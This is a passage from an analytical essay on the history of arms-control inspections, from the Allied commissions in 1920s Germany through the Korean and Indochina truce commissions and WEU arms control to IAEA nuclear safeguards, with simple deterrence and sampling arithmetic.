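The Allies gave no details, and the German government reasonably asked how it could correct faults that nobody had specified. The Allies did not provide a full list until June, partly because it took work to compile and partly because Britain and France disagreed about what should follow. They told Germany that the breaches taken together would let it rebuild an army on the model of "a nation in arms". The Auckland Star's *Arms in Germany* (1925) summarised the inspectors' report, which also accused the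 Germans of concealing weapons and the military training of young people.

Allied troops had occupied the Rhineland, on Germany's western border, since the war and were due to leave its northern zone in January 1925, but the Allies kept them there as a sanction. Britain was prepared to withdraw once Germany had made enough progress, but France wanted the treaty fulfilled completely because it regarded its hold on the Rhine as a protection in itself. The dispute over the last 5% was therefore also about French security, which more inspections could not have resolved.

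### Locarno and the League

The Locarno Pact of December 1925, in which Germany accepted its western borders, changed what the Allies wanted from Germany. They evacuated the northern zone of the Rhineland by 31 January 1926. Tanner writes that the last Allied troops left the Rhineland that month, but Burns and Urquidi make clear that they left only the northern zone. The Treaty of Versailles had set five-year intervals between the zones' evacuations.

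Germany joined the League in September 1926 and pressed the Allies to withdraw the Military Commission, the last of the three. It acknowledged some breaches but said they were too minor to justify foreign supervision. Britain was impatient to end the monitoring, and the Allies accepted Germany's argument. Morgan wrote bitterly that they withdrew the commission despite known violations in exchange for the Locarno treaties. Days before the Allies agreed to the withdrawal in December, the *Manchester Guardian* used a leak from German Social Democrats to report that the German military was producing warplanes, bombs and poison gas in the Soviet Union. The Soviet government confirmed the report, but the Allies did nothing. The commission left on 31 January 1927.

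From then on the Allies had only Article 213, which was strong on paper because a majority of the League Council could order an investigation and no single member could veto it. But a government had to request the investigation first, and Burns and Urquidi state that none ever did and that the League never inspected anything in Germany. Tanner mentions military experts who continued to observe German compliance until 1930, but had no right to visit sites. Without that right they could only keep up the appearance of supervision, and Germany in practice supervised itself.

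### Did the inspectors fail?

TribLive's *What arms inspections wrought*, a newspaper column, cites a 1944 study which concluded that inspectors cannot disarm a country whose government is uncooperative. Tanner also judges the commissions unfavourably, but because he thinks the humiliation of watching foreign officers walk into any barracks did more harm than disarmament did good, and that the issue divided the Allies. He also quotes the German general Groener, who argued in 1933 that the ban on conscription had pushed young men into paramilitary groups, including the Nazis, though Groener had an obvious interest in saying so.

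Shuster disagrees in *German Disarmament After World War I*. He argues that the inspectors destroyed Germany's ability to threaten European security, and that this achievement was later lost as Britain and France came to want different things. Tanner's own evidence supports the claim that the inspectors succeeded at first. Even if Germany had mobilised every man it had trained illegally in the 1920s, he writes, its forces would not have matched the French army on active service, and they had no heavy weapons. Shuster's case therefore looks strong for about 1925, but weaker as a claim about lasting disarmament, because the capacity to design and produce weapons is much harder to destroy than the weapons themselves. According to the TribLive column, the Allies estimated by 1924 that Germany would need only a year to return to wartime levels of arms production.

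Burns and Urquidi say that later research in captured German documents found no important evasion that the commissions had overlooked, but they add that people who break treaties may not leave documents for historians to find. Their conclusion is also hard to reconcile with their own account of the German army's activities abroad. In March 1922 the army signed a preliminary contract for the Junkers company to build aircraft in the Soviet Union, and later arrangements covered pilot training, poison gas and tanks. The public learned of this only in 1926. Article 205 let the inspectors go anywhere in German territory, but their mandate did not cover airfields in Russia.

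Inside Germany, though, the inspectors' chance of detecting violations (p in the deterrence condition) was fairly good, while the chance that other governments would respond (r) fell from near certainty in May 1921 to almost nothing by December 1926. By the time Germany rearmed in earnest, detection was no longer necessary. Hitler publicly renounced the air clauses on 9 March 1935 and announced the return of conscription a week later (Tanner's date of 1934 is a year too early). In June Britain signed a naval agreement with him that set aside the naval clauses as well.

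## Neutral commissions in Korea and Indochina, 1953–1975

The inspectors in Germany worked for the victors, but neither side won the Korean War. When the fighting stopped in July 1953, the American-led United Nations Command, which had defended South Korea, faced the North Korean army and its Chinese allies across a ceasefire line. Each side feared the other would use the truce to build up for a new attack, so they agreed to stop reinforcing and to let a commission of neutral countries check that they had. A year later, the agreements that ended France's war in Indochina set up similar commissions.

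A commission of this kind can fail because its inspectors miss a breach, because its members can't agree that there was one, or because governments ignore its findings. The deterrence condition therefore needs another term, q, for the chance that the commission adopts a finding once its inspectors have detected a breach. If other governments respond only to a finding, the product of p, q and r has to exceed G/(G + S), which is 25% when the penalty is three times the gain. If inspectors detect 60% of breaches and governments respond to 60% of findings, the product is 36% for a commission that always reaches a finding, but only 18%, below the threshold, for one that deadlocks half the time.

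### Ten ports and four neutrals

The Korean armistice (World and Japan Database, *Agreement between the Commander-in-Chief, United Nations Command, on the one hand*, 1953) limited what came into Korea rather than what was already there. Paragraph 13(c) banned additional military personnel, although each side could replace its troops man for man, up to 35,000 a month. Paragraph 13(d) banned additional combat aircraft, armoured vehicles, weapons and ammunition, but let each side replace worn-out or lost items piece for piece with equipment "of the same effectiveness and the same type". Replacements had to come through ten named ports of entry, five in the North and five in the South, some of them inland railway towns. Each side had to report every shipment and what had happened to the items being replaced.

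The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission (NNSC) was to check these reports. The UN Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland, and the northern side nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. The armistice defined a neutral country as one whose combat forces had not fought in Korea, so two Soviet allies qualified. The commission had twenty inspection teams, ten at the ports and ten mobile teams in reserve near its headquarters at Panmunjom, on the ceasefire line. Each team had at least four officers, half from each pair of countries. The NNSC reported to a Military Armistice Commission, in which five officers from each side negotiated without a chairman. The armistice left enforcement to the commanders of the two armies.

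On paper, the NNSC had considerable powers. The senior officer of either side could ask it to inspect the site of any reported violation outside the Demilitarized Zone, the strip along the ceasefire line. This was an early form of challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a suspected breach. The armistice also addressed the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. Inspectors could examine weapons closely enough to make sure they were not reinforcements, but could not study their secret designs. However, the armistice did not say what would happen if the NNSC's four members split two against two.

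### Apples and scrap metal

Jonsson (2006), in *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC*, reports that among the northern ports, only Manpo's railway station and the port of Sinuiju had even limited traffic, and that Sinanju had none. Inspections required two hours' notice, so the teams could not make surprise checks. The North Korean authorities would not show original documents, so the teams could only compare each shipment with what the authorities had announced. They checked about four trains a week at Manpo, and the contents always matched the announcements exactly.

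Sven Grafström, who led the Swedish delegation, described a visit to Sinuiju in November 1953. A party of about thirty, including interpreters and liaison officers, inspected the railway station and found many boxes of apples. At a second station they found scrap metal.

Such inspections tested the correctness of the North's declarations (whether what it declared was true) but not their completeness (whether it declared everything it should have). According to TIME, which covered the dispute in 1957, the North built railway tracks around the named ports and brought in new equipment by the trainload. James Lee, a former adviser to the UN Command whom Jonsson cites, also writes of strong evidence that weapons and aircraft entered by other routes. Both accounts lean towards the UN Command's view, but the two sides' own reports give them some support. In 1954 the British minister Selwyn Lloyd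 gave Parliament the totals up to the end of February, which Hansard, the parliamentary record, printed:

| Reported to the NNSC | UN Command | Northern side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combat aircraft removed | 2,838 | 0 |
| Combat aircraft brought in | 2,434 | 0 |
| Armoured vehicles removed | 378 | 0 |
| Armoured vehicles brought in | 62 | 0 |
| Weapons removed | 57,548 | 9 |
| Weapons brought in | 8,189 | 1 |
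| Personnel arriving | 180,364 | 9,836 |
| Personnel departing | 214,424 | 23,699 |

Lloyd added that the Chinese forces alone were at least as large as the UN Command's. An army of that size is unlikely to have received only one weapon in seven months.

Grafström thought effective control would need about a hundred posts on each side instead of five. Even a hundred might not have been enough if smugglers knew where they were. Inspectors at five of a hundred crossing points have a 5% chance of meeting a smuggler who picks a crossing at random, but a smuggler who knows where the inspectors are will use one of the other ninety-five.

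### The aircraft at Uiju

The mobile teams were meant to cover places where no inspector was stationed. On 12 October 1953 the UN Command asked the NNSC to send one to Uiju airfield, citing intelligence that the North had brought in jet fighters hidden in crates. The Polish and Czechoslovak members asked how such a transport could have been possible and refused to send a team. They later complained of a formal mistake in the request, but the commission checked and found none.

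When a team finally inspected the airfield, it saw many new combat aircraft, according to Lloyd, but Jonsson reports that the team found no crates and did not search the surrounding area. The northern side claimed the aircraft had been there since before the armistice. The Swiss member asked to see the base's flight records, which might have shown when the aircraft arrived, but the commander refused. The Czechoslovak members then proposed a joint report that accepted the northern account. The Swedes and Swiss rejected it, so the commission sent no report.

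The jets at Uiju showed that the NNSC needed a starting count, which had also been missing in Germany, even to check a limit on arrivals. The armistice did not require either side to list the aircraft it already had in Korea, so a jet on a runway did not prove a breach. TIME later wrote that the North had no jets in Korea when the war ended. If so, the aircraft at Uiju were illegal, but no neutral inspector had established this at the time.

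Lloyd listed three ways in which the Polish and Czechoslovak members could obstruct an investigation. They could stop a team from being sent by splitting the vote two to two, leave it without adequate facilities in the North, or prevent an agreed report. The Uiju team got past the first obstacle only after a delay, and then met the other two. The UN Command asked four times between November 1953 and January 1954 for inspections of northern units that it accused of holding South Korean prisoners, and in February it named places where it believed weapons had come in. None of these requests got past the vote in the NNSC. The Swedish member asked that month whether teams should go north only when North Korea admitted a violation.

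The deadlock affected northern complaints too. In August 1953 the northern side asked for an investigation of alleged obstruction of its Red Cross delegation at three prison camps in the South, and the members could not agree on a joint report. Deadlock was possible in Korea from the start because each side had chosen half of the members, whereas in Germany the unanimity rule came only in 1923, as a result of quarrels among the Allies. The inspectors in Korea could not see what was happening at the northern ports, and at Uiju, where there was something to see, they could not agree.

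### How inspection ended

The southern ports were much busier, and at first the teams could inspect troop rotations and shipments of equipment there, but Grafström complained that the UN Command was notoriously careless with its reports. In April 1954 the Command also stopped showing original documents and began allowing inspections of arriving and departing troops only on application, much as the North did.

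*Schlussbericht des Chefs der schweizerischen NNSC-Delegation, Minister Real* (Real, 2023), the final report Real wrote as head of the Swiss delegation in the winter of 1956–57, says that inspection in the South had practically stopped by 1956. The UN Command wanted to avoid incidents with South Koreans, who resented the Polish and Czechoslovak inspectors and now ran much of the port traffic. It offered helicopter flights over the ports instead of inspections on the ground. Real thought these restrictions could hardly be reconciled with the wording or purpose of the armistice. He noticed that the Polish and Czechoslovak members rarely exploited the issue, and supposed that they wanted to preserve the commission no matter what.

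Real also came to distrust the number of inspections as a measure of their quality. In the South, teams often checked minor shipments on paper, but in the North the Polish and Czechoslovak officers insisted on visiting every announced shipment. Real suspected them of trying to make northern inspection look more effective than it was, and told his own officers in the North to use paper checks too.

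The UN Command had some reason to restrict access. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Abolition of the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission* (1954) reports that in May 1954 its commander repeated his view that the communists had exploited their membership of the NNSC, with serious consequences for his forces. Lee accuses the Polish and Czechoslovak delegations of collecting intelligence in the South. Such accusations are hard to check, but the security problem that Coe and Vaynman describe was especially severe in Korea, where half the inspectors came from the other side's allies.

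Dodis (1955), a database of Swiss diplomatic documents, records that in 1955 the commission proposed cutting the ports from five to three on each side and staffing each remaining team from two countries. Sweden and Switzerland wanted to end their task but refused to withdraw on American terms because they feared for their relations with China and the Soviet Union. By January 1956 Sweden was talking with Beijing about moving the teams back to the Demilitarized Zone, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, January 25, 1956* (1956).

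On 31 May 1956 the UN Command announced, without waiting for an agreement, that it would suspend inspections in the South. It blamed northern violations and Polish and Czechoslovak obstruction, and pointed out that it had submitted 1,969 reports on combat material while the North had submitted 162, none of which mentioned aircraft. It also claimed to have cooperated fully with inspectors, which Real's account contradicts. On the evening of 8 June it told the NNSC to leave the three remaining southern ports the next day. The four members met after midnight and voted unanimously to recall every team, including those in the North. Jonsson points out that the suspension violated the armistice, because both sides had to agree to any amendment.

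The UN Command said it would still observe 13(d), but on 21 June 1957 it renounced that paragraph too, until the military balance was restored. TIME reported that the North by then had more than 500 jet fighters and 25 airfields, and that American F-100s able to carry atomic bombs would soon move to the South.

The NNSC's failure is difficult to separate from Washington's wish for better weapons in Korea. The UN commander had suggested dropping both 13(c) and 13(d) in January 1955. According to Jonsson, American officials easily agreed that Poland and Czechoslovakia were hostile, but had more trouble proving northern violations. An agreed report on Uiju might have helped them. The United States acted without one, so q mattered less than it does in the extended deterrence condition. The American response removed the limit for both sides.

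The American scholar Fred Iklé, whom Jonsson quotes, called the NNSC "worse than useless" because it could not stop northern rearmament but inhibited the American response. His criticism may be fair for the years before 1957, though it would be more convincing if the UN Command had also kept the rules. Jonsson notes that weapons and equipment came into the South too, after a defence treaty of October 1953.

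### What the commission was still good for

After 1956 the NNSC stayed at Panmunjom and compiled reports from the two armies. Real had warned that this work would become a pure farce if the UN Command abandoned paragraph 13(d). From July 1957 the commission evaluated only reports on personnel.

Yet both sides wanted the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission (NNSC) to stay. The South began to appreciate the NNSC once it no longer hindered rearmament. Tore Wigforss, a Swedish colonel who served with it in 1957, thought that having neutral officers where a new war would begin restrained any aggressor. His successor reported that officers from the northern side privately called the NNSC the only obstacle to a new war. Charles University's *Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission and Repatriation Commission* also credits it with helping to resolve disputes, but describes the Czechoslovak delegation's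 activities after 1957 as more or less purely formal.

Jonsson concludes that the NNSC contributed to peace. The evidence is thin, since it consists largely of compliments to the commission and the opinions of people who served on it, and American troops stationed in the South presumably also deterred an attack. It is easier to support the more modest claim that the NNSC let both sides show, with little effort, that they still recognised the armistice. That role did not stop North Korea from dissolving the Czechoslovak delegation in 1993, after Czechoslovakia split in two, or from forcing the Poles to leave in 1995.

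### An odd number of members

The Geneva agreements of July 1954 ended France's war in Indochina and divided Vietnam until elections due by 1956. The *Agreement on the Cessation of Hostilities in Viet-Nam* (World and Japan Database, 1954) set terms for arms that closely resembled Korea's. It banned reinforcements, allowed piece-for-piece replacement through seven entry points in each zone, and required two days' notice of each shipment. It also banned new military bases and military alliances.

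But the commission that supervised them, the International Commission for Supervision and Control, had three members. Canada sided with the West, Poland sided with the communists, and India, the chair, was in neither camp. Separate commissions with the same membership supervised the agreements in Laos and Cambodia, according to a guide by the historian Edwin Moise of Clemson University. The commission in Laos issued four interim reports, the last covering the year to May 1958. The one in Vietnam issued eleven and continued until 1973.

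The three-member Vietnam commission could decide most matters by majority. It needed unanimity on violations that might restart the war, and the agreement named two kinds: an army's refusal to make the agreed withdrawals, and an armed incursion into the other side's territory, waters or airspace. If the members disagreed about one of these, they had to send majority and minority reports to the governments that had taken part in the Geneva Conference. The commission also needed unanimity to propose amendments or to reduce its own work. Findings on illegal arms imports did not require unanimity, so India could join Canada or Poland to find a violation by two votes to one.

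*The Role of the International Commission for Supervision and Control* (2019) says that Indians liked to think of their country as the only real neutral power, but that India also had political, cultural and economic interests in the region. The Government of Canada acknowledges in its official history of the mission, *International Commission for Supervision and Control*, that no member was absolutely neutral, including Canada. Majority voting prevented either bloc from suppressing a finding on its own, though it did not make the members impartial.

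### Watching the wrong ships

Fourteen fixed teams, seven in each zone, watched the entry points. Each team had two members from each country and could not leave its assigned area. Mobile teams were supposed to cover the borders and the gaps between the fixed posts, but needed the local commander's agreement to go further inland. According to the Canadian history, neither government ever let them work as intended.

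The commission did well where the parties wanted the same result. Within a year it had overseen the French withdrawal and the transfer of power to the two Vietnamese governments. But its control of arms imports was "a complete failure", according to the Canadian history. Both governments kept inspectors away from a port or airfield when an illegal cargo arrived. The teams also delayed inspections by requiring unanimity before acting, which the Geneva agreement did not require. By the time they agreed to look at a ship or a site, any embarrassing incident was over. According to the Canadian history, their inspections never found anything.

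*We Open the File*, a North Vietnamese pamphlet in the Marxists Internet Archive, quotes the commission's own reports on obstruction in the South. In one case, a team was recalled 97 days after the commission requested consent, without having been able to investigate. In another, soldiers prevented witnesses from appearing. The pamphlet is propaganda and its examples are selected accordingly, but they fit the Canadian account, which blames both governments.

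The United States openly kept a military mission, the Temporary Equipment Recovery Mission, in South Vietnam. The commission could not force the mission's staff to leave, but it recommended that they do so by June 1959. In its next report, the commission moved the date to 31 December 1960, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1960).

### The special report of 1962

On 2 June 1962 the commission reported violations despite a member's objection, which the NNSC had not managed to do at Uiju. It found sufficient evidence, "beyond reasonable doubt", that North Vietnam had sent armed and unarmed personnel, weapons and supplies into the South to support attacks on the government there. It also found that South Vietnam had violated the agreement by accepting increased American military aid. Hansard (1962) reprints a British diplomatic note containing these findings. Poland dissented, and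 India wrote a refutation, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. The published report also included letters protesting Saigon's and Hanoi's lack of cooperation with inspections for war material.

The finding went to Britain and the Soviet Union, the co-chairs of the Geneva Conference. Britain emphasised the North's violations and argued that they came first, since the commission had recorded complaints of northern subversion from 1959, while American aid had intensified only in December 1961. Britain proposed that the commission concentrate on further northern violations and consider posting mobile teams on the borders. In a note that Hansard printed that July, the Soviet government replied that American violations had caused the situation.

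Each co-chair therefore accepted the half of the report that suited its ally. The report also said that South Vietnam had persistently denied the commission the right to inspect since December 1961. When a member of Parliament raised this, the minister replied, according to Hansard, that Britain had already suggested asking both zones to cooperate again and that Moscow had not responded. The third vote had broken the deadlock, but the governments that received the finding were on opposite sides of the war and ignored the parts that were inconvenient.

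The Polish delegation clearly sided with Hanoi. *Ciphergram No. 7237* (1963), a Polish official's cable from May 1963 published by the Wilson Center, describes talks in Hanoi that confirmed a principle of "not activating" the commission. That November, another Polish official reported that North Vietnam intended to justify its next move by citing the commission's organisational and financial difficulties, and to avoid the political issues (Chodorek, 1963). The two parties were supposed to share the commission's costs equally, so either could weaken its own monitor by withholding money and then cite the shortage against it. Chodorek's cable does not specify who was behind with payments in 1963.

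Open warfare made the commission irrelevant. In March 1965 North Vietnam told the commission that it was no longer welcome in Hanoi and that the government could not protect its staff from American attacks. The seven northern teams left. The commission formally existed for almost eight more years, but by 1970 Canada had only about twenty military personnel in Vietnam, down from a peak of 82 in July 1955.

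### Four members again in 1973

The Paris Agreement of January 1973, under which American forces left Vietnam, replaced the old commission with an International Commission of Control and Supervision. Its members were Canada, Indonesia, Hungary and Poland. As in Korea, the commission was split evenly between anti-communist and communist governments, and it had no member that could break a tie, as India could on the old commission.

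The first teams, each with two officers from every member, flew out of Saigon on 2 February. *Vietnam Accord Supervisory teams inspect stations*, a Reuters dispatch in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, reported that fighting was still raging five days after the ceasefire took effect. At Phan Thiet, on the coast, officers from all four countries watched through binoculars as South Vietnamese aircraft dropped incendiary bombs on communist positions a few miles from their headquarters. Kramer's *Vietnam Peace Teams Get Along Fairly Well, Can't Get Organized*, a Wall Street Journal report, found little open discord among the monitors but few decisions. They saw the fighting but had no power to stop it, and an even split among the members made it harder to agree on what to report.

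Having learned from its years on the earlier commission, Canada joined the new one on condition that it could leave if the commission proved ineffective. It withdrew after a few months. A member's threat to resign could in principle put pressure on the parties, because a resignation would show the world that the ceasefire was not working. But Canada's withdrawal did little to hurt whoever was breaking the ceasefire, since Iran took its place and the commission continued.

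A shortage of money was a more immediate threat. On 18 September 1973 AP, the American news agency, reported that the commission might collapse unless it received funds to pay its debts within a week, and that it had drawn up a plan to withdraw its teams from the field. AP's sources said part of the problem was that North Vietnam and the Vietcong, the communist forces in the South, refused to pay their share. The war continued until North Vietnam's army took Saigon in April 1975.

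## Inspecting declared nuclear material and German arms production, 1954–1991

The commissions in Korea and Indochina worked between enemies, but a small agency in Western Europe inspected allies for three decades. In August 1954 the French parliament rejected a joint European army, leaving Western governments with no agreed way to rearm West Germany against the Soviet Union. That October they agreed on a looser arrangement, the Western European Union (WEU), which joined West Germany and Italy to Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Raflik writes in *Arms control* that the WEU's Agency for the Control of Armaments was meant above all to reassure the French.

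### Inspecting one's allies

West Germany promised not to make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. The Western European Union's *Modified Brussels Treaty* (1954) also barred it from making strategic bombers, most guided missiles, submarines above 350 tons and other warships above 3,000 tons. The WEU Council, made up of the member governments, could relax these additional limits by a two-thirds majority if West Germany asked and NATO's supreme commander recommended it. To avoid singling out the Germans, all seven members accepted checks on the heavy weapons they kept on the European mainland, such as tanks and guns larger than 90 mm.

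The agency had about fifty staff, about twenty of them weapons experts. Each year it sent governments a questionnaire on their stocks, production, trade and defence budgets, and compared the answers with NATO's records, American and Canadian figures on military aid, and the specialist press. It then sent out teams of three inspectors. According to the agency's own account, *Le contrôle des armements dans le cadre de l'Union de l'Europe occidentale* (WEU Agency for the Control of Armaments, 1971), one inspector always spoke the host country's language and usually came from that country. The team checked a site's books against the national declaration, then counted the weapons, or a sample of them if the stock was large. Where a weapon was banned outright, they looked for signs of production. They had to report any breach at once to the Council, which could act by simple majority, so a suspected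 state could not block action by itself.

In fifteen years the agency made about 850 on-site checks, roughly as many as the Allied commissions of the 1920s made each month. It made 20 in West Germany in 1960, 18 in 1961 and 22 in 1962, and a British minister told Parliament that the agency was satisfied with the results (Hansard, 1963).

An October 1954 press report in Papers Past said that inspections would include "snap checks" and free access on demand. But surprise visits to private factories needed a legal basis, and the convention signed in December 1957 to provide it required every member's ratification. Hansard's *Western European Union Armaments Control* records that West Germany was among the first three to ratify. In 1971 the agency was still waiting for the rest, and national authorities always knew of a visit in advance. Advance notice became so customary that in 1975, after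 inspectors visited two French missile sites, a division head complained that the sites had received less than 24 hours' warning, too little time to prepare their production figures. The CVCE's *Armaments control*, a Luxembourg archive catalogue, summarises his note.

The Germans gave the agency little trouble. They took until the end of 1963 to assemble the twelve divisions they were allowed, so for years there was no excess to find. Britain and France were more difficult. Britain had kept its own territory outside the agency's remit in exchange for stationing troops on the mainland, and then argued that its depots on the mainland belonged to NATO and that only NATO could inspect them.

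France kept the agency away from its nuclear weapons. Under the treaty, once France started producing them in earnest, the Council was to decide by majority how many France could hold on the mainland. The French government objected in 1961 that American atomic weapons in Europe, which the WEU could not control, had changed the situation. In 1975 the agency noted that there were still no controls on either country's weapons. France alone had opposed recruiting a nuclear expert in 1959, and the agency said in its report for 1967 that it still had none.

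The inspectors adapted to these refusals. According to the CVCE's summary, a 1958 report on visits to French factories said relations were most friendly because the agency had accepted the limits the French set. By December 1970, inspectors had noticed that France had not declared Mirage V fighters built for Israel but held back by an embargo. Nobody was keen to accuse an ally over a questionnaire, so the agency's head of information proposed informally inviting the French to supply the missing figures.

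Another gap was that West Germany had promised only not to make atomic weapons on its own territory. In 1957 France, West Germany and Italy secretly agreed to cooperate on weapons, including atomic ones, and the French defence minister proposed that German researchers come to work in France. Raflik reports that the WEU learned of the agreement afterwards. The Allied inspectors of the 1920s had faced much the same problem when the German army moved its work to Russia.

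Raflik credits the agency with restoring trust between France and Germany. It may have helped, but both countries also belonged to NATO and relied on American protection, so the agency's contribution is hard to isolate. Tanner judges that the controls on German rearmament, which ended only in 1986, mattered more politically than militarily. They were also shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, because the Council relaxed them as they began to constrain West Germany. West Germany had little reason to cheat when it could have a limit lifted by asking. In May 1961 the Council allowed it to build eight destroyers of up to 6,000 tons, twice the original limit (Hansard, 1961). The treaty text records six amendments to the warship clause by 1973, though a British minister counted five (Hansard, 1980). The Council cancelled the clause in 1980 and the limits on missiles and bombers in 1984.

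West Germany's most important promise was not to make atomic weapons, but the agency checking it had no nuclear expert and was poorly equipped for the job. West Germany made a similar promise to a much wider group of states in 1975, when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and the inspectors who checked that promise knew a great deal about nuclear material.

### Keeping accounts of nuclear material

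Under the NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Article III obliges these states to accept safeguards, meaning verification by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in Vienna in 1957 (article reprinted in Hiroshima for Peace, *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*). The treaty imposes no such duty on the five states it recognises as nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The IAEA's model for safeguards agreements is *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972).

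A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, and an enrichment plant raises that share. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant separates it out. Inspectors can weigh and measure both materials, so under safeguards they track the materials rather than search for weapons.

The state first sets up a national accounting system and declares all its nuclear material in an initial report to the IAEA. Inspectors verify the report, which provides the starting count that inspectors in Germany and Korea had lacked. From then on, the state reports every change.

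The state also provides design information on each facility, including its layout and how material moves through it. Inspectors compare the drawings with the building and decide where to measure the material entering and leaving. Before 1991, the design of a new plant was normally due only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so a state could legally almost finish building a plant before telling the IAEA about it.

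For each area of a plant, the operator then draws up a material balance, usually once a year:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 900 kg, ships 870 kg and finds 145 kg at the end. It should have 150 kg, so 5 kg is unaccounted for. Somebody may have taken it, but it may also be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly off. If measurement errors have a standard deviation of 9 kg, about 1% of a year's receipts, then a gap of 5 kg is unremarkable. Inspectors could catch a real loss 95% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, only if the loss were at least about 3.3 standard deviations, or 30 kg, which is enough for several bombs.

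Measurement alone is too imprecise at a large plant, so the IAEA also uses seals and cameras. An intact seal shows that nobody has opened a container since the last measurement, and a camera records whether anyone has moved it. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's tutorial *Understanding IAEA Safeguards*, inspectors return regularly to check the seals and collect the recordings.

Inspectors also compare the plant's records with the state's reports, count items, and measure some of them with radiation detectors or send samples to a laboratory. However, a state can reject individual inspectors, and it usually has between a day and a week to prepare for a routine visit. The model agreement limits routine inspectors to agreed "strategic points" in declared facilities, whereas the officers in Germany in the 1920s could in principle go anywhere.

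Each year's work ends with a conclusion about each state. Before 1991, the standard conclusion was that material under safeguards had remained in peaceful use or was otherwise adequately accounted for.

### How much, and how soon

No accounting system can detect the loss of every gram of nuclear material, so the IAEA had to decide how large a loss would matter. It uses the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material that might be enough for a state to make a nuclear explosive. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, quotes the official definition, which allows for unavoidable losses in processing. The timeliness goal sets how soon inspectors should be able to detect that such an amount is missing.

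| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The IAEA aims for faster detection when material is closer to a weapon, because it tries to match the detection time to the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb components. According to glossary passages in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the IAEA assumes that the state has already built the plants it needs and has made and tested every other part of the bomb.

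Neither threshold leaves much margin. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, so a skilled state might build one from less than a significant quantity. The IAEA also estimates that converting plutonium metal for use in a bomb takes only seven to ten days, so inspectors could meet the one-month goal and still arrive after the bomb was finished. Deterrence would then depend on a penalty larger than the gain from cheating. When the IAEA evaluated its own work, it gave more weight to the quantity goal than to timeliness, according to a book chapter from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2017), an American think tank.

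### How many items to check

A fuel store may hold thousands of sealed containers, too many for inspectors to open. Iran's safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which follows the model agreement, therefore lists "statistical techniques and random sampling" among the inspectors' methods.

Suppose somebody has tampered with a fraction f of the containers. An inspector who picks one at random finds an untouched container with probability 1 − f. If there are many containers, the chance that n random picks are all untouched is about (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one that somebody has tampered with is therefore

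P ≈ 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If f is 1%, 300 checks give a probability of about 95%. If f is 5%, about 60 checks give the same probability. The total number of containers hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 300 checks work about as well on a million containers as on ten thousand. The same arithmetic applies to any long list of similar items, including logs of AI workloads.

Inspectors use the significant quantity to decide which f to plan for. In a store of 1,000 cans, each with 2 kg of plutonium, a thief who wants 8 kg has to empty four cans, so f is 0.4% and the formula gives about 750 checks. That is more than necessary, because the formula applies when inspectors put each can back before picking the next. Without replacement, the chance of missing all four cans is about (1 − n/1,000)⁴, which falls to 5% at about 530 checks. Inspectors would still have to measure more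 than half the store to protect one bomb's worth of plutonium, which helps explain why seals are so useful.

A careful thief would instead take a little from many cans, which raises f but makes each theft harder to detect. If a measurement catches tampering only half the time, inspectors have to replace f with f/2 and make about 600 checks rather than 300. They therefore run quick tests on many cans to find empty ones, and precise tests on a few to find small shortages.

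The rule also works only if the inspectors choose at random and the operator can neither predict the choice nor swap the items once he knows it. Most importantly, every item has to be on the list. If the plutonium sits in a building the state never declared, f is zero for the declared containers, and inspectors who check every one still have no chance of detecting the breach.

### From the inspector to the Security Council

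An inspector who finds a discrepancy cannot seize material or close a plant. The IAEA first asks the operator and the state for an explanation, which presumably resolves most discrepancies by revealing a clerical error or a faulty scale. If doubts remain, the Director General reports to the Board of Governors, which consists of 35 member governments and decides most matters by majority. The Board can tell the state to correct the problem. If it finds non-compliance, it can report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force.

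Proof of diversion is rarely available, and the agreements do not require it. According to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2022), the Board may also find non-compliance if the IAEA cannot verify that there has been no diversion. This is an improvement on Korea, where the commission could report nothing after a commander at Uiju airfield withheld the flight records. A state that withholds its records from the IAEA gives the Board a reason to act. The VCDNP warns that the agreements do not define key terms precisely. This gives the Board flexibility, but using the terms inconsistently could damage the system's credibility.

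The IAEA's own penalties are minor compared with the value of a nuclear weapon to a state that wants one. The Board can cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of material the agency supplied. It can also recommend suspending a state's membership rights, but the General Conference, in which all member states vote, has to approve that by a two-thirds majority. Anything stronger depends on the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members, the same five that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers, can veto a resolution. In the deterrence condition, majority voting in the Board raises q, the chance that the commission adopts a finding, but the veto can still reduce r, the chance of a response, to zero for a state that a permanent member protects.

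Governments had reasons to limit the agency to reporting what it found. An inspector can establish that 8 kg of plutonium is missing, but no state would let an inspector judge whether a government took it for a bomb or decide whether to risk a war over it. This division of roles also protected the inspectors, who had to return to the same plants the following month. It faced no real test before 1991, since the Board had never found a state in non-compliance.

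### What nobody had declared

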